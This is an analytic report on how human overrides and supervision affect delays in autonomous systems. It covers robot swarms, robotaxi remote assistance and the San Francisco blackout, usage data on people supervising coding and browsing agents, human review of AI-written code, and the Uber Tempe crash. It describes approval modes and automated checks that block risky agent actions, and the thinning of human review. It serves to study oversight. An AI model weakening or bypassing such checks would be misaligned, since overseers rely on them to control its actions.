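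By design, the operator and the robot never had trouble in the same place. If the sensor had failed while the operator was busy with the cards, the team would have had no good option to switch to. In practice, the advantage of switching depends on how often one can cope when the other cannot, and on whether the operator notices in time. Participants had also practised with both kinds of trouble before the timed maze runs, so they knew what to expect.

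Even in the condition without a joystick, the experimenter told the participant to free the robot by joystick when it got stuck in a corner. This kept the runs comparable, but it removed the longest delays that an unsupervised robot might have, so the comparison probably understates how much time an occasional takeover saves.

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) notes that in the earlier experiment, how often people switched modes and which mode they preferred did not necessarily depend only on performance. A person may keep the joystick because they enjoy driving or distrust the robot. The paper therefore develops a system in which the robot can also start a switch, based on a continuous measure of its performance.

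### Commands that work better when they come later

When a user neglects a single robot, its task usually takes longer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes experiments by Goodrich and colleagues with four control systems that gave a robot different amounts of autonomy. Performance fell as the user neglected the robot more, but it fell less when the robot had more autonomy.

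In a robot swarm, many simple robots follow local rules, such as staying close to their neighbours and matching their direction. The group needs time to settle after a command, and a new command that arrives too soon can take longer to carry out than the same command sent later. Researchers call this neglect benevolence, because leaving the swarm alone for a while improves the result.

An operator may tell a swarm to gather and then to move north. If the second command arrives while the robots are still scattered and facing in different directions, some may set off north while others follow neighbours that have not yet turned. The group can then split and have to reassemble. If the operator waits until the robots are close together, they are more likely to turn as a group.

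The time at which the swarm finishes is the delay before the command plus the time needed to carry it out. Suppose that a command sent after t seconds takes 40 + 60e^(−t/20) seconds to carry out. The swarm then finishes after

t + 40 + 60e^(−t/20) seconds

Waiting one more second is worthwhile as long as it shortens the movement by more than a second. In this example, that stops being true when 3e^(−t/20) = 1, which gives t = 20 × ln 3, or about 22 seconds.

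| Command sent after | Time to carry it out | Swarm finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 s | 100 s |
| 10 s | 76 s | 86 s |
| 22 s | 60 s | 82 s |
| 40 s | 48 s | 88 s |
| 60 s | 43 s | 103 s |

An operator who waits 22 seconds before commanding the swarm finishes 18 seconds sooner than one who commands it immediately. Waiting until the swarm has almost completely settled takes too long. Unlike a stalled robot, which may free itself, the swarm still needs the command but is not ready to follow it at first.

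The best time to send a command is hard to calculate for a real swarm. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, describes a formal method that computes how long the swarm would take to settle after commands sent at different times, then picks the best time. The method requires a good model of the swarm and a complex calculation. The survey suggests that an interface might instead estimate the swarm's readiness from the time since the last command, how accurately the robots keep their direction and how well they stay together. Earlier research had linked the last two measures to neglect benevolence.

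Studies of larger or changing swarms have mostly addressed other questions. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* recorded how long online volunteers took to push objects with simulated swarms. The experiments varied the number of robots, what the user could see, the control method and the amount of random movement, but not the delay before a command. In a task that involved pushing an object through a maze, a certain number of robots worked best, possibly because of the relative sizes of the robots, the object and the passages. Volunteers also became faster with practice. The researchers timed only successful attempts, so the results leave out people who gave up.

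In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), operators monitored robot swarms that grew or shrank. When a swarm shrank slowly, the operators' workload stayed high for a while even though they had fewer robots to watch. Their performance hardly changed. The operators only monitored the swarms, so the experiment does not show whether this lingering workload would delay a command.

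Some swarms cannot take direct commands. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) tested a method based on herding, in which a person influences the swarm through one helper robot, as a shepherd works through a dog. People performed better and had a lower workload when the helper could carry out set movements by itself than when they steered it directly. The study did not test when the helper should act, but it notes that in real conditions obstacles will sometimes hide part of the swarm, and an operator who can't see whether the robots have settled will find it hard to time a command well.

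## Operating records of robotaxis and driverless trucks

Driverless taxis and trucks request human help on public roads every day, but nobody runs the same trip both with and without that help, the way Robinson and colleagues tested search robots. Most of the evidence comes from companies' statements to officials and cities' records of incidents. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator, asked seven companies how their remote workers support their vehicles, and all seven replied.

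### One request from start to finish

A vehicle requests help when it meets something its software can't interpret with confidence. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives the example of a driverless truck that comes to an unusual road closure. A robotaxi may find unfamiliar traffic controls in a pick-up area. According to Motional's reply, its car then stops, sends a remote worker information about the situation and proposes a plan.

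Not every request stops the vehicle. According to Waymo's reply, its robotaxis continue to make driving decisions while they wait for an answer, and sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the situation before anyone answers.

Software then assigns the request to a free worker. At Waymo, that worker must hold a certificate for the type of question and returns to a general pool after answering. Tesla's workers watch a queue of requests but can't connect to a car until the software assigns it to them.

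The worker may answer a question, approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Before acting, the vehicle checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect. Waymo describes a car that waited to follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

If nobody answers a request for remote help, the vehicle is supposed to make a safe stop. Aurora's trucks, for example, would pull off the freeway. If remote advice can't solve the problem, Motional may send staff to the car, which can lengthen the delay from seconds to the time it takes someone to drive across town.

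A request delays the trip only if the answer comes after the vehicle has had to slow down or stop.

### What the seven companies allow

Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported on the inquiry in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which lists link latencies that some companies supplied in later correspondence. The table combines these latencies with the original replies.

| Company | What a remote worker can do | One-way link latency | Time from request to answer |
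|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No figure | No figure |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a driving choice | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No figure |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | No figure |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | No figure |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph | No figure | No figure |
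| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | "A matter of seconds" on average |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | No figure |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that permits remote driving beyond a short nudge. Its workers may take control only briefly, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and they have tried everything else. Tesla said in its reply that this avoids waiting for a first responder or an employee to come and move the car. If a stranded car has to travel 50 metres to clear a junction, a remote driver at 10 mph would take about 11 seconds, while an employee might need 20 minutes to get there.

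Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

According to research cited in the Markey report, remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. A car at Tesla's 10 mph limit travels 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla gave Senator Markey no latency figure, although its figure would be the most useful of any company's.

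### How long a request waits for a person

Markey also asked for the average and worst-case time from a vehicle's request until a person begins to deal with it. Only Waymo addressed this. Its answer, a "matter of seconds," covers transmission both ways and the time the worker takes to review the request and respond. Waymo gave no exact average or worst case.

May Mobility and Nuro gave only link delays, which exclude the time a request waits in the queue and the time the human takes to respond. Aurora replied that an unanswered request should not affect safety, because the truck would make a safe stop. Motional and Zoox gave no figure, and Tesla did not answer the question. At least two companies have relevant records, since Motional assesses its workers partly on how long they take to connect to and resolve a request, and Waymo assesses its workers on handling time.

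The Markey report criticises Waymo for using workers in the Philippines, partly because their connections have two-thirds more latency than those of its American workers. The extra latency adds little to the total wait for advice. A message to the Philippines and back takes about 0.2 seconds longer, which is 2 per cent of the total if an answer takes 10 seconds.

Fatigue could affect response times more than distance does. Aurora's remote workers work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks, while May Mobility requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. None of the replies includes a comparison of response times at the start and end of a shift.

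### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty at any one time for Waymo's 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If all the vehicles were on the road and each request took 30 seconds to answer, one request per vehicle about every 21 minutes would keep the agents constantly busy. The actual request rate must be well below that if agents normally answer within seconds.

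The same figures give an upper limit on the average human attention per trip. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars complete more than 400,000 trips in that time. Even if the agents did nothing but answer requests, they could spend an average of no more than about 1 minute 46 seconds on each trip.

That limit applies only to the agents' time. Passengers may be delayed for longer if the car has to wait for an agent who is busy with another car, or for less time if the car keeps driving during the exchange. Calculating the effect on trip time would require the number of requests per trip, how long the cars stood still for them, and how long the cars would have been stuck without help.

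All seven companies refused to disclose how often their workers intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is little guide to its cars, which resolve most requests themselves. The objection is fair, but Waymo could have reported only the requests that a person answered.

Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. The cars have presumably become better at driving around such obstacles. But these figures are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total number fell or whether trips became faster.

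### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but a car sometimes also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it can go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that the car then waits until an agent responds. Waymo was in effect using a consent rule at junctions where a car requested confirmation.

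The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a sudden rise in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. The city's record of the day is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two accounts give this timeline:

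| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic and they have to move it |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a car that is blocking an ambulance |
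| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

In one incident involving a Waymo car, an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a stationary one delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers the count of 42 too low because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

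Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. (Its summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that must be the number of stops, since many cars stopped more than once.)

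Each of these stops lasted at least two minutes, so they totaled at least 53 hours. The true total is probably much higher, but Waymo has not published it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxis and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company would not give the number of stops at a hearing on 9 January. Waymo released the number three weeks later but did not answer the judge's question about how long the stops lasted. It again declined to give their duration when the city's supervisors asked in March.

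The 53 hours cannot all be counted as time spent waiting for an agent. Waymo says that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that experts would have to review each stop to determine whether the car needed help. It has not said how many such stops occur on a normal Saturday.

City staff who tried to get cars moved had to wait for Waymo too. Dispatchers called its first-responder hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

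### Whether Waymo had too few agents

A surge can overwhelm a remote workforce that normally has plenty of spare time, as the queueing models predict. But the number of dark signals alone does not explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had taken place within one hour, each had produced one request, and 70 agents had been on duty, each agent would have received a request every 36 seconds. That is a heavy load, but the crossings were spread over a longer period and only some produced requests.

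Something else must have added to the agents' load or reduced their capacity. Cars that never got across also sent requests, and agents had to support Waymo's other cities. Only some agents may have held the right certificate, or each answer may have taken longer in the chaotic traffic. Waymo has not published how many agents were on duty that day or how many requests the cars sent.

Another possibility, which Smith calls speculation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, is that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of workers alone. He noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent should then help the car in front first, but the software has to detect that the requests are connected.

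Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). This seems right about the decision to continue the service for almost an hour after the surge began. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's incident manager told supervisors the company had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because its procedure is to get riders to their destinations. However, the confirmation rule was part of the cars' design.

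### How Waymo changed the rule

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there the reason for the dark signals. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes a Waymo product director as saying that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals and gave its hotline staff more training.

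This change would probably have prevented much of the backlog. Five hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge, so even a slow decision to mark the region would have come in time. The change also means that nobody checks a car's decision to cross. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and has not published how often an agent told a car not to go. If agents stopped even a few dangerous crossings, cars that no longer request confirmation will need to be better at recognising them.

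More staff would have shortened the queue without removing the check. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in emergencies, but the company would not say when its capacity would increase. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its remote workers' workload and can add staff or take robotaxis out of service if necessary. Withdrawing cars early reduces that workload, but passengers then have to find other transport.

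### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a remote agent gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, the wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes the incident. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to wait on a road like this one.

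A robotaxi with no passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

The Markey report treats the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their vehicles reject dangerous advice. The case does show a gap in that protection. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but this car had requested help with a fact its own system could not determine, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer, particularly if the road ahead was clear.

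The report also raises the possibility that the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of link latency. Both explanations are unlikely. The agent worked in Michigan, whereas the licensing complaint concerns Waymo's overseas staff. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them too.

The wrong answer presumably got the car to its destination sooner, since a correct one would have kept it waiting until the bus had finished loading. A bad override can therefore produce both a short response time and a short trip. A possible safeguard is to ask a second agent whenever the first says that a suspected school bus is not loading children. A needless wait would delay the car by perhaps a minute, while a wrong decision to pass could kill a child. This would add to the agents' workload, but only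 for these rare questions.

Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after earlier incidents with school buses. The NTSB is also investigating another incident from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. The NTSB's account of the January incident is preliminary and gives no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

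### The argument over safety

The companies argue that a slow answer is not dangerous, because the vehicle still controls its own steering and braking and can stop by itself. A collision in Santa Monica, California, is consistent with this description. The NTSB reports that a Waymo car braked but struck a child, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb only after the collision. Waymo told Markey that over 127 million miles its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas.

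Critics reply that a car can avoid a crash and still do harm by blocking the road. Smith writes that pausing in an active traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, should arguably not count as a safe stop. By his reasoning, a car that does this while waiting for help may not qualify as level 4, the industry's term for a vehicle that handles its own failures within set conditions.

The power cut supports the critics on this point, because crash statistics do not include a patient who waits 40 minutes longer for an ambulance. The statistics are still relevant to whether robotaxis make roads safer overall, and a rule that made cars less cautious at dark junctions could cause crashes. The better solution is probably for a waiting car to move out of the way when it can, so that it does not delay everyone else.

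Tesla (2026) told the utilities commission that its cars in San Francisco had completed every ride during the power cut, but Smart Cities Dive points out that those cars had human drivers on board. A driver can judge a dark junction immediately, without joining a queue, so Tesla's record shows the advantage of having a person in the car, not of its software.

Missy Cummings, who led several of the drone experiments described earlier, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Koopman call for extra permit requirements once a fleet exceeds a certain size. A size threshold fits the queueing problem because drivers can go around ten stalled cars, but hundreds that need the same few people can block the routes those people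 would use to reach them.

### New rules and bills in California

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Emergency officials can also order vehicles out of an area, and Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the order. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

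The 30-second limit would have applied to the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone, but not to a car's request for confirmation at a dark signal. Even if the call had been answered within the limit, a field team in December would still have had to get through the traffic to reach some of the cars.

A state bill, SB 1246, would require companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions that could take place at once, according to CalMatters. If this covers only the network and not the staff, vehicles could all connect and still wait for a person. The bill would also set emergency response standards for remote operators and for local technicians who attend stranded vehicles (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). As of 19 August 2026, it was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly. On 4 September, the California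 Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issued a proposed decision on robotaxi services, *Track 1A Decision* (2026).

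## Usage data on people supervising software agents

Two companies that make software agents have published figures on how often people step in, while robotaxi companies refuse to disclose how often their remote workers do. Most of the figures concern coding agents, which edit a programmer's files and run commands. Researchers have also run small experiments with browsing agents, which click and type on websites.

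### How people supervise an agent

A user can step in before the agent starts, while it works or after it finishes. Each way of supervising corresponds to a form of the consent or veto rule, or to a request for help.

| What the user does | Type of rule | What waits |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a plan | Consent rule for the whole task | The agent, once |
| Approves each action | Consent rule for every step | The agent, at every prompt |
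| Has a few seconds to reject each action | Veto rule with a window | The agent, briefly at every step |
| Lets the agent run and interrupts it | Veto rule without a window | Nothing, but wrong work has to be redone |
| Answers the agent's questions | Request for help | The agent, until the user replies |
| Reviews the finished work | Consent rule for the result | The result |

In software companies, an agent's finished work is usually a pull request, a set of proposed changes that somebody checks before merging them into the shared code. The agent can start another task while it waits for the review.

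These arrangements affect how long the agent runs, how long people attend to the task, and how long it takes until somebody accepts the result. Suppose a developer spends 2 minutes describing a task and the agent works for 12. The agent also asks a question, which the developer takes 1 minute to answer after 20 minutes in a meeting. The pull request then waits three hours for a colleague, who reviews it in 6 minutes. The result took 3 hours 41 minutes, but the agent ran for only 12 minutes and people attended to the task for 9, so an agent twice as fast would have saved only 6 minutes.

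### How long an agent runs before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

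A longer turn does not necessarily mean a longer task. An hour's work counts as two 30-minute turns if the agent asks a question halfway through, and a faster model shortens a turn without making the user more involved. A typical session also contains several turns, about four according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions and reports about ten agent actions per user prompt.

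### From approving actions to interrupting them

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Under that rule, a user who starts a long task and goes to lunch may come back to find the agent waiting for approval to run its first command.

In the February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with around 10 sessions.

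Anthropic interprets this as a change in method as users gain experience, from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but new and experienced users may also differ in other ways. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, and may give it harder tasks.

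In the study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that a novice's prompt led to about five agent actions, while an expert's led to about 12. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. However, Claude, the model behind the agent, rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A smooth session could therefore make its user look more expert.

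Users who must approve every action check many actions for each one they reject. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of plans. If a prompt takes 5 seconds to check and a plan takes a minute, users spend about 167 seconds checking prompts per rejection and about 154 seconds checking plans. These times are similar, but rejecting a plan can prevent a whole task from going in the wrong direction, while rejecting an action stops one step.

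In August 2026, on most of its individual and team plans, Anthropic began replacing these approvals by default with an automated check that blocks risky actions. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted this mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. Those customers chose to adopt it, so the mode may not have caused the increase, and producing more pull requests does not mean that each task finished sooner.

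### Why people interrupt and why the agent asks

Users sometimes interrupt an agent that has made no mistake. In the February study, Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In 7 per cent, the user had received enough help to continue alone, so the override ended the agent's work early without correcting anything.

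The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). In 12 per cent of stops, it needed a password or other access, which the user could often have supplied at the start. The study does not measure how long the agent waited for each answer.

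Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes, so the drop in interventions may not have caused the improvement.

All these figures come from Anthropic's analysis of its own product's logs, and Claude classified the reasons for stopping and the complexity of the tasks. Outsiders cannot check the underlying conversations.

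### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4–8 hours involved at least one human intervention. The agent itself might have finished such a task in 40 minutes or run overnight. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The company does not specify what counts as an intervention, so the figure may include anything from a one-line hint to a complete change of approach.

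The figure also doesn't measure how much the interventions helped, because it covers only successful tasks. Suppose 60 out of 100 tasks succeed, 33 of them with an intervention, and 40 fail, 36 of them with an intervention. More than half of the successful tasks would then include an intervention, but tasks with an intervention would succeed 48 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for tasks without one. This difference would not prove that the interventions did harm, since people tend to step in when a task is already going badly.

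By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday. Even if researchers supervised all day, they could spend an average of only about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work. The real figure must be lower, because they also have other work.

### How much attention time agents save

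METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate how much time Claude Code saved seven of its technical staff, using 5,305 of their transcripts from January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. The ratio of estimated to actual time ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

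The numerator is a model's estimate of something nobody observed, and every estimate of what an override saved has the same problem. Users also choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks that would each take an hour by hand, gives ten easy ones to an agent, spending 12 minutes on each, and does the rest alone. In the transcripts, work goes five times faster, but the total time falls only from 20 hours to 12, a factor of about 1.7.

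Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning tasks at random, but only if the participants cooperate. In an update on its experiments with software developers, METR (2026) acknowledged selection problems and suggested that shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would improve compliance.

### Shared control of web tasks

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a veto rule on a browsing agent. The agent highlights the button or text box it is about to use and explains why, then acts unless the user objects within five seconds. The user can also pause it, take over for several steps and hand control back. Three of the researchers acted as users on 27 tasks, such as finding a post in a forum. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

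| | Agent alone | Person alone | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 48% | 89% | 95% |
| Human steps per task | 0 | 9.93 | 1.14 |
| Total steps per task | 5.48 | 9.93 | 7.50 |

Occasional help nearly doubled the agent's success rate. The advantage of shared control over a person working alone is less certain, because the difference of six percentage points amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks, and the users had designed the system themselves. With a much weaker model, shared control completed 81 per cent of tasks, fewer than a person alone, and required 4.15 human steps per task.

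Huq and colleagues counted steps instead of seconds, and fewer human steps do not guarantee a faster task. If each human step takes 5 seconds, a person alone needs about 50 seconds. Under shared control, the human steps take about 6 seconds and the agent's 6.36 veto windows take up to 32 seconds. If every window runs in full, the task takes longer than it would for a person alone once the agent spends more than 12 seconds working out its steps, or about 2 seconds on each. The user clicks less under shared control but has to keep watching, because each window closes after 5 seconds.

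*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft browsing and coding system that applies the consent rule more selectively. The user first edits and approves a plan. The agent then scrolls through pages without asking, but always asks before irreversible actions such as uploading a file. A second model decides doubtful cases.

The system's developers tested how much help from a user improved its accuracy on 162 questions that required web searches, files or calculations. A language model with a written solution to each question played the user. The system answered 30.3 per cent of the questions correctly on its own and 51.9 per cent with the simulated user, although it asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks.

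This probably overstates how much a little guidance can achieve. The improvement was about 35 questions, but the simulated user supplied the final answer itself on about 29, or 18 per cent of all questions. Its written solution often contained that answer. Unlike a real person, a simulated user also never keeps the agent waiting.

The same work gives running times for a different set of web tasks, which the agent attempted alone. The median was 113.9 seconds for successful runs and 236.7 seconds for failures. A long run is therefore a reason to check on the agent, but not necessarily to stop it, because there were 464 successes and 99 failures, and many of the slow runs may have succeeded.

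Twelve people also tried the system on three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices. Their main complaint was that it was slow. Many wanted to leave the agent running in the background, and one said that watching it constantly "defeats the whole purpose". Several wanted to approve payments but thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Two preferred to get several questions at once so they would switch tasks less often. Some also found it hard to work out what the agent had done while they were away, so leaving it alone saved attention at first but made the next intervention slower.

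*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) used the same system and also had twelve people supervise three tasks at once. It measured whether the user and agent together reached the user's goal, which allows for users who change their minds partway through.

### Whether human review becomes the slow step

Faster agents produce more work for people to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

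Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The company's total grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
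| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew about 1.7 times, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. Each person's capacity for careful review barely changed, and most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment or received no human review.

Careful review also became slower. He and colleagues measured the time from the first saved change to the merge or rejection. Among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth initially took more than about 63 hours. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the threshold peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because more of them bypassed careful review.

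Human review therefore became the slow step, and the company responded mainly by requiring less of it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain.

After adjustment for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests in the same month. They may have been more complicated in ways that size doesn't measure. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may not see the same increase in output or the same pressure on reviewers.

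Data from 224 organisations suggest that AI only partly explains why some pull requests go unreviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors probably account for it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but it had been only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

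Pull requests can be accepted very quickly when nobody reviews them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people had produced with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. They also closed faster on average than other kinds of pull request. If a pull request merges in an hour and a fault in it later takes a day to repair, the recorded time to acceptance is still one hour.

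## Accidents in which an override came late, wrongly or not at all

Accident investigators reconstruct single failures in detail, sometimes to the hundredth of a second, while usage logs cover thousands of ordinary overrides with little detail about each. The best-documented cases involve an Uber test car, American Patriot missile batteries, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

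### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel and could brake or steer at any moment, which amounts to a veto with no fixed time window. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

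| Time before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drove at 44 mph | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2–2.5 s | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicted no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | Planned to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
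| 1.2 s | Predicted a collision and held back its brakes for one second, without an alert | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Handed over control | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

The operator spent about 4.6 of the last 5.6 seconds looking down, and began to steer about a second after looking up. Almost all of her delay in responding was therefore time before she noticed the hazard. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In the last three minutes she looked towards the bottom of the console 23 times.

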